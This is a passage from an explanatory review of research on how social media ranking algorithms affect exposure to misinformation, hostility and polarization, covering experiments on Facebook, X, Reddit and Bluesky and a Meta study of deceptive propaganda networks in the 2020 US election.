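The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one was not Facebook's usual feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) showed that Facebook's emergency measures around the election had reduced the misinformation in it. Readers might therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation. Rizoiu counts 63 such measures from around early November and cites a re-analysis that puts the reduction at about 24%.

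By a rough calculation, without the measures the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about a quarter higher than the ranked feed's, instead of two-thirds higher. This assumes that the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. If the ranked feed's actual share is set at 100, the chronological feed's was at least 167, and the ranked feed's would have been 100/0.76, or about 132, without the measures.

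This correction is generous to the critics because the experiment began more than a month before early November. But it may also be too small, because widely shared false posts had been declining on Facebook since July, and González-Bailón and colleagues suspected that the company had made changes it did not disclose. The experiment is therefore good evidence about Facebook's ranking during an emergency but weak evidence about its ranking in an ordinary month.

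The objection has to be judged separately for the null results on attitudes. The emergency measures did not undo the random assignment, so the groups remained comparable. In the chronological-feed experiment, the measures probably widened the gap in misinformation between the groups, which should have made any effect on beliefs easier to find. The objection is stronger for the untrustworthy-source experiment, where the measures narrowed the gap because Facebook had already reduced the misinformation in the feed from which the researchers were removing bad sources.

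### Friends on the normal feed

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that someone moved to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found in ranked feeds and reshared. Ranking therefore still affects the chronological group indirectly, so the measured difference between the two groups tends to be smaller than the effect of switching everyone.

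An earlier Facebook experiment on voting showed users a message that let them share that they had voted and see who else had. The message directly added about 60,000 votes, and its effect on those users' friends added another 280,000, more than four-fifths of the total.

This affects the reshare experiment less directly, because the software removed every reshare from the participant's feed, whichever feed the friend was using. Friends could still spread a story in other ways. If Daniel saw the water story and wrote his own post about it, or brought it up at dinner, Ruth would still hear it. The experiment also left chains of reshares almost untouched elsewhere, since its participants were only about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users. It can therefore show the effect of removing reshares from one person's feed, but not the effect of ending resharing across a whole country.

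Researchers could measure that by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have long used this method to test their own products, but the election project assigned people individually. Small effects would be harder to detect with clusters, because friends resemble each other. A sample of 23,000 people in 230 clusters would contain much less independent information than 23,000 people assigned individually.

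### Three months after years of use

The participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiments began. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Political opinions could likewise outlast whatever formed them. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the list of accounts a person follows, and their influence could persist there because none of these treatments changed the list.

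Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects that had built up before the experiment. They looked for signs of such effects and found that the treatment's effects did not differ by how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against a built-up effect, since newer users' opinions might be less settled. But if ranking has most of its influence in the first year or two, someone who had used Facebook for five years would show no more change than someone who had used it for 12.

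The researchers also thought that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarization, even though showing them less had not reduced it. For ethical reasons, they had tested only a reduction in such content. A later experiment on X, which the company did not run, tested switching a ranked feed on as well as off.

These objections explain how an experiment could miss a real effect on attitudes, but they are not evidence that the effect exists. They also do little to weaken the findings on exposure. The researchers recorded what appeared in people's feeds, so the changes in reshares, incivility and political news don't depend on how long an opinion takes to form.

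### When ranking changes what people post

All of these experiments changed what participants read, but the people writing posts were still writing for everyone else's ranked feeds. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that writers learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. BuzzFeed described this kind of effect in 2018 when it complained that it felt pressure to make bad content.

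An experiment on individual readers can't detect such an effect. Suppose that 6 of every 100 posts from the accounts Ruth follows would be hostile if no platform had ever ranked by engagement. After years of ranking, the people who run those accounts have learned that hostility gets engagement, and 8 of every 100 posts are hostile. Ranking selects from these posts, and 12 of every 100 in her feed are hostile. An experiment that moves her to a chronological feed compares 12 with 8 and finds amplification of 1.5, but the full effect of ranking is 12 compared with 6, a ratio of 2. If the two extra hostile posts in every 100 have hardened people's opinions, they have done so in both groups, so comparing the groups' averages won't show it.

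Clementson concludes that weak short-term effects on readers' opinions can coexist with serious risks to the information available to everyone. This is a sound criticism of how people interpret the null results, but it doesn't establish how large the effect on authors is. The evidence for that effect in Facebook's internal documents comes mostly from publishers and political parties describing their own behaviour.

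Experiments can also miss effects that favour a platform. A Page that loses its audience after two false posts has a reason to check the next one, which would benefit people in both groups of an experiment. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues could measure what happened when they hid the remaining posts from untrustworthy sources, but they could not measure how many false posts Pages had decided not to publish because of the penalties.

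## Experiments run without the platforms' help

Meta's experiments mostly took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. To test the reverse, or a kind of ranking that no company offers, researchers have had to change feeds without a company's cooperation. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers ran four large experiments of this kind on X, Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter.

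### Changing a feed from outside

The simplest method is to pay people to use a particular feed setting. X lets users choose between the For You and Following feeds, so researchers can randomly assign each participant to one of them. This tests X's real ranking, including the parts X keeps secret. However, participants know which feed they are using, researchers mostly have to rely on participants' own reports that they stayed on it, and the method can't test feeds that X doesn't offer.

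A browser extension gives researchers more control. When a participant opens X in a browser, the extension intercepts the batch of posts that X sends and passes the text to the researchers' server, which scores each post and reorders the batch. The browser then displays the new order as if it had come from X. People in the control group install the extension too, so their feeds load just as slowly, but they see X's original order. This method doesn't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

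On an open network, researchers can build the entire feed. Bluesky publishes its code and a live stream of all public posts, and lets anyone write a ranking that other people can choose as their feed. The researchers know exactly how their ranking works, but they have to write their own imitation of engagement-based ranking, which may behave differently from the rankings X and Meta use.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

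In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to either the For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States and first asked which feed they already used. About three-quarters used For You, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers paid $2.50 to each person who returned for the final survey. Of the 4,965 who did, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

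This design amounts to two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the ranked For You feed, and about half of the 3,759 who started on For You switched to the chronological feed. The others kept the feed they started with.

Turning on the ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of the people who turned it on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who turned it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

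Switching the ranking off changed the same index of opinions by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants, so a small sample can't explain the result. Based on the published figures, any shift in a liberal direction was smaller than about 0.03, whereas a full reversal would have been 0.12.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. So some people changed their minds about issues in the news without coming to dislike the other party more. Opinions seem to have changed among Republicans and independents but barely among Democrats, though Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare such groups reliably.

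### Accounts that people kept following

The researchers begin explaining the difference between switching on and switching off by looking at what X showed people. Several hundred participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the For You posts and 14.6% of the chronological ones. Political activists accounted for 27.3% of the For You posts, compared with 21.5% of the chronological ones, and news outlets for 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

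Some people then followed the accounts they had discovered. Some participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also followed a larger number of conservative activists, but not of liberal activists.

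Suppose Ruth has always used the Following feed. She tries For You, sees an activist's angry posts about the council and follows the account. When she goes back to Following, she still sees the activist's posts. Someone who has used For You for years may have followed dozens of accounts this way, so switching the ranking off removes much less influence than switching it on adds. The same process could help explain why Meta's chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes.

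Gauthier and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, though the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

The experiment's weakness is that nobody switched the ranking on and then off again. The people who switched it on were still using For You when they answered the final survey, so the posts X was showing them then could explain their opinions even if the accounts they had followed had no effect. The researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing these people with others who had used For You all along.

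Those two groups might respond differently for other reasons. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

One comparison in their data does fit the idea of a lasting effect. The measure of anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.9% among people who switched the ranking on, 41.0% among long-standing For You users who kept it, and 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. We would expect this if seven weeks were enough to bring newcomers to where regular users already were. It could also be a coincidence, since people had sorted themselves into the two starting groups.

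Researchers could run a stronger test by switching the ranking on for some users with chronological feeds, switching it off after seven weeks, and surveying the users a few months later. They could also ask half of them to unfollow any accounts they had added. If only those who hadn't been asked to unfollow kept their new opinions, the followed accounts would be the likely cause.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

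Switching from one feed to the other changes the amount of news, entertainment and hostility at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change only the hostility. *Science* published the study in 2025.

The researchers' software picked out the political posts in each participant's For You feed, and a language model checked them for eight features. These included animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They treated a post with at least four as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

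The experiment took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days, and then the treatment groups saw an altered one for seven days. In one part, with 727 people, the researchers moved hostile posts so far down the feed that the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other part, with 529 people, they took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and added ones that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

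The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals almost reach zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak, but they are more convincing together because they point in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

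Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so by a rough calculation one group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other only about four more. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether a hostile post had more effect when the researchers added it than when they took it away. If it did, the reason may be that people are especially sensitive to hostile posts from their own side.

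Short surveys inside the feed also asked about emotions. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more hostile posts reported increases of about the same size. When the researchers asked at the end about the past week as a whole, the differences were not significant.

About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That possibility is harder to rule out when people have changed the setting themselves.

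In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, though they say a larger study might find small changes. Saveski told Makin in Scientific American that a version of the tool for phone apps would be technically harder to build. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects last.

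### Five other ways to rank a feed

A much longer experiment followed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their extension applied these methods on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds.

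The table shows what each method did, its effect on affective polarization in standard deviations, and its effect on the minutes people spent on Facebook and X each day.

| Method | Change to the feed | Polarization | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and respect | −0.015* | −0.30* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and lowers insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
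| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that both Democrats and Republicans should find valuable | −0.011* | +0.06* | −0.51 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19* |

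\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines ratings of the two parties with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each. Two methods had statistically significant effects individually, but they weren't necessarily better than the other three, because the margins of error overlap.

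The researchers also express the effect as a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. The average gap was about 40 degrees, so it shrank by around 4%. Taken alone, this result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The measure also differs slightly from the one Piccardi and colleagues used, since people can narrow the gap by cooling towards their own party as well as by warming to the other. The estimates suggest they did some of both.

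Almost 17,000 people completed the first survey, but many soon removed the extension, and only 3,739 answered the last one in January. People dropped out at similar rates whichever feed they had, so the comparison between groups is still fair. Those who remained may be unusually patient with slow-loading feeds and long surveys. By January they had used the new rankings for three to four months, so the result is unlikely to be a brief reaction to their novelty.

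### What the new rankings cost

On average, the new rankings cut people's time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, and raised their time on X by 0.32 minutes. The extension recorded only desktop browsing, which typically averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X. Time therefore fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Over the three platforms together, it fell by about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

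The paper's subtitle includes the words "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits the X result much better than the Facebook one. A company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to give up 7% of its users' time for such a small change in attitudes. The result for X is more surprising, because it suggests that X's own ranking was not holding people's attention as well as it could have. Replies may be part of the reason, since X gave them a great deal of weight at the time, even though people often reply to posts they would rather not have seen.

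Participants with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of the difference came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that people may dislike posts that contradict their assumptions.

The surveys also showed people recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to be false, and asked which were true. None of the five methods made people significantly better at this, including the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with reliable news. The methods also had no significant effect on well-being or support for political violence, though people became slightly more trusting of others in general.

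### Building feeds on Bluesky

For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady and colleagues built three feeds and assigned 2,000 active Bluesky users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One was chronological. Another was based on engagement and selected popular posts from the past day and week that were most like the posts a person had already engaged with.

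The researchers designed the remaining feed, which they call "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of the most extreme users. It ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher, and it penalized accounts that posted more than five times in a day. If the man with the water story posted about it every half hour, this feed would soon push his posts down, whether or not they were true.

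The engagement-based feed contained more toxic political content than the chronological one. The biggest increases were in moral outrage and political content, which rose by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. This result agrees with the audits of X and is easier to interpret because the researchers wrote the ranking themselves. They also filtered hate speech and spam out of the posts they collected, so a commercial feed with weaker filters might show people worse material.

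The engagement-based feed also led users to see their network as more hostile to the other party and to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. If Ruth sees ten furious posts about the council every evening, she may conclude that most of the town is furious and that nobody minds the insults. Both conclusions could be wrong, and she could reach them without becoming angrier herself.

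On Bluesky, a diversified feed showed people less toxic content than an engagement-based feed and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The type of feed had no significant effect on how people posted, liked or shared.

Bluesky's users lean left, so the feeds might have affected a more conservative population differently. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting small changes in people's own feelings about the other party. The original plan had about 530 people in each group, and Nature's reviewers warned Brady that this was probably too few, because the effects in earlier field experiments were much smaller than an experiment of that size could detect. The final groups were only somewhat larger.

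### Comparing the results

| Platform and year | Treatment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 | Ranking switched on for seven weeks | Opinions on policy and news | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, 2023 | Ranking switched off for seven weeks | Opinions on policy and news | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | Affective polarization and party identification | None detected |
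| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts for seven days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, 2024 | More hostile posts for seven days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings for up to six months | Affective polarization | Down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement-based feed instead of a chronological one for eight weeks | Outrage and political content | Up about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after |
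| Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement-based feed instead of a chronological one for eight weeks | Perceived hostility to the other party | Increased |

The findings on polarization probably differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argues that changing whose politics people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The numbers are consistent with this. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of a category that made up about a tenth of the feed. In the audit that used AI-run accounts on X, the share of polarizing posts was only about a quarter lower in Following than in For You. The two categories are not identical, but switching to Following is clearly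 a milder treatment.

Platforms also differ in how much political content there is to rerank. About 32% of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw were political, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very few political posts. For the median Facebook user in 2020, the figure was 6.9%. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the fall in polarization shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. Most of the benefit might have come from changing X, but the shrinkage might also be chance, because the estimate from the smaller sample is too imprecise to rule out the full effect.

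The results also depend on what is measured. People may still be forming their opinions of a particular war or criminal investigation, while their feelings about the two parties could go back decades. This would explain how switching X's ranking on could change those opinions in seven weeks without changing feelings about the parties.

But the results conflict less than they appear to. Daniel Gayo Avello, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says that Piccardi and colleagues' findings appear to contradict Meta's experiments. Yet Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of roughly 3 degrees or more, so they could have missed one of 2 degrees. Likewise, the margin of error around Gauthier and colleagues' null result for polarization includes a change of 0.027. The same small effect can be statistically significant in one experiment and not in another.

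### How much a small effect matters

If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person who switched X's ranking on would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person who stayed on the chronological feed about 53% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For the effect of the five alternative rankings on polarization, it is a little under 51%.

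Researchers often translate such effects into years of national change. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1 degrees with about three years of rising polarization in the United States, and Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with about two and a half. The comparison gives a sense of scale, because the national trend is slow too. But the national change lasted, whereas Piccardi and colleagues measured their effect the day after the experiment ended, so readers could wrongly conclude that a week with a better feed undoes three years of damage. The comparison also doesn't show whether feeds caused the national trend.

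An average rise of 2 degrees could also come from a large change in a few people. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of people they compared, which is some evidence against a large effect confined to one of those groups.

Small effects can matter when a feed reaches millions of people. If 5 or 6 in every 100 change their answer about a criminal investigation into a presidential candidate, that is a lot of voters. But we can't multiply that figure by the number of people on X, because it comes from people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. Most users already had the ranking switched on, and the experiment can't directly show how it had affected them.

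Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone. The rankings would then work on phones, friends would pass on less hostile material, and people who post for a living would have a reason to write more constructively. These predictions are reasonable but untested. Publishers and political parties said that they had adapted to Facebook's 2018 change by becoming more negative, and they might adapt to a ranking that rewards compassion by learning to sound compassionate.

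### Friends and relatives in these experiments

None of the four experiments isolates posts that arrive through family or close friends. Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts by their politics and by type, such as news outlets, activists and entertainers, so a cousin's account would probably have gone into the category for other accounts. Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move based on their content, regardless of who wrote or shared them.

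The alternative rankings on Facebook treated friends' posts the same way as everyone else's. If Daniel wrote an angry post about the council, Diverse Approval could have replaced it in Ruth's feed with a senator's post about bridges. Ruth would then have seen less hostility but also less from her brother, and the results can't show which change mattered more. Stray and colleagues asked people whether they had recently had a meaningful connection with others on each platform, but combined the answers with those to other questions about people's experiences.

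On Bluesky, the researchers distinguished between posts from accounts a person follows and posts from other accounts. One of Nature's reviewers had objected to an early version of the plan because participants would have opened new, anonymous accounts with no connections to friends, family or colleagues. The researchers partly solved this by recruiting existing users, but many people on Bluesky still follow mostly strangers.

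These methods also tend to leave out people who find computers difficult. Participants had to change a setting and remember not to change it back, install a browser extension, or already be active on a fairly new network. If less skilled users react more strongly to what they see, these experiments probably underestimate the average effect.

Researchers could use an extension to test the role of friends directly. They could ask participants which accounts belong to relatives and close friends, then hide political reshares from those accounts for one group and an equal number of similar reshares from other accounts for a second group. A third group could see the same posts without the sharer's name, to test whether Ruth reacts differently to the water story when she doesn't know that Daniel shared it.

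## Propaganda campaigns: exposure records and case reports

The man who invented the water story posted it once, from his own Page. If he had posted it from 50 accounts with made-up names and photographs, he would have been running a deceptive network. Even if those accounts posted a great deal, Ruth might not see any of it.

Once a campaign is exposed, outsiders can count its accounts and posts, but they usually can't tell how many people saw the posts, because only the platform records that. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's exposure records. The study was part of the same project that ran the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

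### What the networks posted

The study covers 49 networks removed by Meta that targeted Americans between June 26, 2020 and February 15, 2021. Meta classed 13 of them as political, including five from Russia, two from Iran and two from the United States. It classed the other 36 as financial, most of them from the Balkans and South Asia. The financial networks typically used political stories to draw people to websites full of advertisements. One group in Bangladesh promoted live streams of a second Trump inauguration, then asked people to pay for a streaming service that did not seem to exist.

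These networks are deceptive because they hide who is posting. Their posts can be true, so a study of these networks is not a study of misinformation. Several financial networks copied articles from Fox News and other American outlets. The supplement to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* counts about 2.8 million posts and reshares about politics or social issues from the largest political network, but only about 13,000 of any kind that the researchers labelled potentially false. The true number is probably higher, partly because a reshare could lose the label.

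Many of the posts weren't political. Politics and social issues made up 65% of the political networks' Facebook posts and 32% of the financial networks'.

The networks' posts reached 36.8 million people on Facebook, or 14.6% of its adult US users, and 3 million on Instagram, or 1.9%. Advertisements reached only half a million people on Facebook who had not seen an ordinary post. Appel and colleagues consider these totals a minimum, because Meta may have missed some networks and no longer had all the data on others. The totals also leave out comments, which some networks used heavily.

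### More accounts did not mean more viewers

Three networks reached nearly 80% of the Facebook users who saw any of this material. The table compares them with two networks that ran far more accounts. The last column is calculated from the average views per person reported in the study's supplement.

| Network | Facebook accounts | People reached | Reached directly | Reached through outside reshares | Share of views from outside reshares |
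|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge (United States) | 261 | 13.4 million | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 77% |
| Hacked comedy Page (Kosovo) | 7 | 10.5 million | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 33% |
| Second Kosovo network | 13 | 9.7 million | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 52% |
| Pakistani network | 676 | 2.4 million | 2.3 million | 0.2 million | 4% |
| Truthmedia (a dozen countries) | 534 | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | 0.7 million | 19% |

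Some people saw a network's posts both ways, so the two middle columns add up to more than the total. "Directly" means the post came from one of the network's own accounts, whether the person followed the account, was friends with it or was recommended the post.

The Pakistani network had almost 100 times as many accounts as the group with the hacked comedy Page but reached less than a quarter as many people. The hacked Page already had an audience, so the hackers did not have to build one. A report that gave only the number of accounts would wrongly make the Pakistani network look more important.

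The study's main conclusion, that reshares by outside accounts were crucial to the three largest networks, is clearly right for the number of people reached, but the last column shows that reshares mattered less for the number of views. Reshares reached 97% of the second Kosovo network's audience but supplied only about half of its views, because people who saw its posts directly had an average of 36 views each, compared with fewer than two for people who saw them through reshares. Reshares supplied a third of the hacked Page's views.

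This difference matters if repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim. If seeing it once is enough to start a rumour in a town, the number of people reached is the better measure.

### Rally Forge

In the summer of 2020, according to Appel and colleagues, the Arizona marketing firm Rally Forge ran fake profiles on behalf of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization. The profiles impersonated Americans of many backgrounds and political views, and presented thousands of posts as their own opinions. Facebook banned the firm that October. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Facebook bans marketing firm running ‘troll farm’ for pro-Trump youth group* (2020) mentions a Washington Post investigation that found the campaign had recruited teenagers to spread conservative messages.

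The firm's own accounts reached 1.3 million people on Facebook, and reshares by outside accounts reached 13 million. About 12.1 million people, or nine in ten of its audience, saw its posts only through reshares.

Half of its posts got five reshares or fewer, but the average was 139 because a few were reshared far more. The median depth of its reshare chains was one step. The widely shared false posts in the Facebook sharing records had a median depth of 11, but those records covered only posts with at least 100 reshares.

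The chains may have been short partly because the people closest to the network did so much of the resharing. People who saw posts directly from Rally Forge reshared them an average of 1.8 times each, compared with 0.1 times for people who saw them through someone else. If Daniel followed one of the fake profiles, he might reshare several of its posts. Ruth would see them under his name but usually wouldn't reshare them.

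Across all 49 networks, only 5.67% of the people who saw the posts on Facebook reshared any of them, or about 2.1 million people. They made 5.9 million reshares, more than four-fifths of which were of Rally Forge's posts.

Jennifer Pan, one of the study's lead authors, says in Stanford University's *Research reveals financial motives behind deceptive political posts* that networks with an outsized reach have to "gain traction among ordinary users". She suggests that people might treat a post differently if they knew it was clickbait from a business instead of someone's sincere opinion, though the study did not test this.

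### Unaffiliated does not mean friends

The Rally Forge figures don't show how many of the 13 million Americans got the propaganda from friends and relatives. An outside account could be a person, a Page or a group, and the published reach totals don't separate them. Ruth might have seen a Rally Forge post because Daniel reshared it, because a Page with a million followers did, or because a stranger put it in the buy-and-sell group. The 13 million is therefore the upper limit on how many people Rally Forge's posts reached through friends' reshares, counting only the part of the network that Meta detected.

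Even a reshare by a person may not come from a friend, because people can follow strangers' public profiles. Appel and colleagues also could not tell whether the networks had sought out accounts with many followers. A campaign that persuades ten popular Pages to repeat its posts works quite differently from one that relies on 100,000 people like Daniel, but in both cases the reshares would count as outside reshares.

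Meta decided which accounts belonged to a network and told the academics little about how it did so. If it missed some of Rally Forge's accounts, their reshares would count as reshares by unsuspecting outsiders, and the academics had no way to check for this.

### Who saw the posts and who passed them on

For most networks, viewers on Facebook were older and more conservative than the average user. They also spent more time on the platform and were more likely to be among the fifth of users who saw the most content from untrustworthy sources. Some of this reflects heavy use, because people who spend more time on Facebook see more of everything. The political comparison relies on Facebook's software to classify users, and only 59% of the survey participants it labelled conservative described themselves that way.

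People who saw the posts through reshares were much like those who saw them directly. If reshares had mainly carried propaganda from a few enthusiasts to a cross-section of their relatives, the people who saw the reshares should have looked more like Facebook users in general. But people's friends tend to resemble them, and the ranking may have shown the reshares to those most likely to respond.

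Older Facebook users reshared Rally Forge's posts much more often than younger ones. For every 1,000 users, there were about four reshares among those aged 18 to 29, 11 among those aged 30 to 44, 30 among those aged 45 to 64, and 49 among those aged 65 and over. These averages include the great majority of users, who never reshared one of the posts, and are not adjusted for how often people reshare in general.

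The audience also depended on the content. Men reshared Rally Forge's posts more than twice as often as women. Women reshared the hacked comedy Page's posts, which were mostly about subjects such as parenting and food, more than five times as often as men. No single type of person seems to fall for deceptive networks.

These records support the claim that older people shared more of this material, but like the other sharing records, they did not measure technical skill.

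### How much people saw

People reached on Facebook viewed the networks' posts an average of 4.8 times in nearly eight months. The most exposed 1% of Facebook users accounted for 55% of the views, or about 38 views each. The others who saw any of the posts averaged just over two.

On Instagram, 1% of users accounted for 96% of the views, an even higher concentration than on Facebook. But only 1.85% of Instagram users saw any of these posts, so that 1% was more than half of the audience. On Facebook, the top 1% was only about 7% of the audience. The Instagram figure is therefore less extreme than it sounds when only people who saw the posts are counted.

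One network, which Meta traced to Mexico and Venezuela, reached 95% of the Instagram users who saw posts from these campaigns. Its posts were viewed 68.6 million times by 2.8 million people, an average of 24 views per person. Instagram's figures count only original posts, so they don't measure how much reshares added.

Appel and colleagues looked at survey participants who had seen content from a deceptive network on Facebook in the 41 days before the election. On average, this content made up 0.3% of the political posts they saw there, and at the 99th percentile it made up 3%. At the average rate, someone who saw 1,000 political posts in that time would have seen three from a deceptive network. The other 997 could have included many hostile or false posts from people using their real names.

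### Effects on beliefs

Appel and colleagues also examined whether people who saw these posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones, trusted the election less or clicked on more partisan news. Only two networks had reached enough of the survey participants for this analysis, the one with the hacked comedy Page and one from North Macedonia. Both were financially motivated, so the analysis doesn't cover Rally Forge.

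People who had seen or engaged with the posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones and more likely to click on partisan news than people who had not. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers compared people of similar age, politics and habits. People who already distrusted the media were more likely both to click on such posts and to doubt the election, so the posts may not have caused the doubt.

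The adjusted results are not good evidence that the posts were harmless, either. The researchers found that a fairly modest unmeasured difference between the groups could change the estimates, and they warn against treating the results as evidence for or against an effect. A randomized experiment would be more convincing, but it would need far more exposed people than this project had.

### Whether ranking helped the networks

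Appel and colleagues could make one randomized comparison, using Meta's 2020 experiments. Some participants had spent three months with a feed that was chronological, had no reshares, or had fewer posts from like-minded sources. The researchers checked how many people in each group had seen anything from a deceptive network.

About 11.9% of people with the normal feed had been exposed to the propaganda campaigns, compared with about 8.5% with the chronological feed and 8.1% without reshares. Showing people fewer like-minded posts made no significant difference.

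People with a chronological feed also used Facebook less and saw fewer posts overall, which could explain some or all of this result. As a share of everything people saw, the networks' posts did not change significantly in any of the three groups. Ranking may have increased exposure to the deceptive networks only by keeping people on Facebook for longer, or it may also have favoured the networks' posts. The sample was too small to tell, since most participants saw nothing from the networks. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the project's main results.

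Surprisingly, removing every reshare from the feed still left two-thirds as many people exposed. Some of them may have followed the hacked comedy Page, and others may have seen the posts in parts of Facebook that the experiment did not change, such as a group's own page. Most of the exposure in this sample came from two financial networks, so the result can't show how much removing reshares would have limited Rally Forge.

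### Facebook's troll-farm report

By contrast, an internal Facebook report from October 2019 seems to show that the platform itself was mostly responsible for spreading troll farms' posts. A troll farm is an organization that posts provocative or misleading material from accounts that hide who is behind them. Jeff Allen, a data scientist who left Facebook that October, wrote the report. Sydney Business Insights gives its main title as "How Communities are Exploited on Our Platforms". MIT Technology Review obtained the report and described it in September 2021.

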